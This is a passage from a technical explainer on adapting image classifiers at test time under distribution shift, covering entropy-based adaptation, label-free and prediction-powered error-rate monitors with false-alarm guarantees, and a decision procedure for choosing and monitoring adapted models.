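The method uses the same bets to adapt the model. It moves the entropies back towards their source distribution instead of minimising them, so it changes the model very little when there is no shift. On the most severe version of ImageNet-C, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA.

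The method assumes that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Bar and colleagues note that label shift alone could trigger needless adaptation. Confident errors may not raise entropy. The monitor also measures the entropies of the adapted model, whose training pushes them back to normal, so normal entropies do not show that accuracy has recovered.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) monitors the error rate instead. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the source error by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The bounds hold simultaneously at all times, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, 20% in the paper's experiments.

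Without labels, the monitor flags predictions whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The true error rate is

share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged.

Only the first term can be measured on the target without labels. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the second term minus the third is no larger on the target than the second term is on the source. Under that assumption, the target error is at least the share of predictions flagged on the target minus the share flagged but correct on the source. If those shares are 45% and 10%, the error is at least 35%, before allowing for sampling error.

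This assumption protects against false alarms but not against missed failures. If a model is confidently wrong and flags only 15% of its predictions, the lower limit on its error is 5%, whatever the true error is. Checking the assumption also requires target labels.

In tests, the monitor raised no alarm on unshifted ImageNet images and raised one within 25 steps under severe noise. It also detected a version of Tent that had collapsed. After each update, the monitor resets its threshold on 1,000 labelled source images, and a collapsed model is probably wrong on most of those too. The monitor missed failures of two methods that adapt only the final layer until it was changed to track distance from the nearest class centre instead of uncertainty.

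Averaging the error rate over all batches since deployment delays the alarm. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 143 batches to pass 15%.

A few labels make the guarantee stronger. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the unlabelled inputs and true labels to correct that model's bias. If the second model's labels imply a 20% error rate, but understate the error by eight percentage points on the inputs with true labels, the corrected estimate is 28%. Bad labels from the second model delay the alarm but do not invalidate the limit on false alarms. The true labels must come from a random sample of current inputs.

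Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm about 160 steps later, at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at about step 800. The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm, so most of the benefit came from the true labels.

### A decision procedure

Most developers will have more than one of these resources and can combine the steps.

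- With several source domains, use pooled source validation to remove poor settings. Test the finalists on a held-out source domain if its shift resembles the expected one. Keep some labelled source data for checking adapted models later.
- With unlabelled target data, first decide which kind of shift is plausible. Reweight source validation only if covariate or label shift is credible and the effective sample size is large enough. Include the unadapted model among the candidates, reject any adapted model that has lost much source accuracy, and rank the rest by a score that their training did not optimise. If the evidence for adaptation is weak, use the unadapted model.
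- With a few target labels, label a random sample first to reject failures and estimate accuracy, then label disagreements between the finalists. Train on labels only if enough remain for testing. During deployment, keep labelling a small random sample for the monitor.
- With none of these, deploy the unadapted model that did best on held-out source data, pass unfamiliar inputs to a person, and treat its accuracy on the target as unknown until someone has labelled a random sample.
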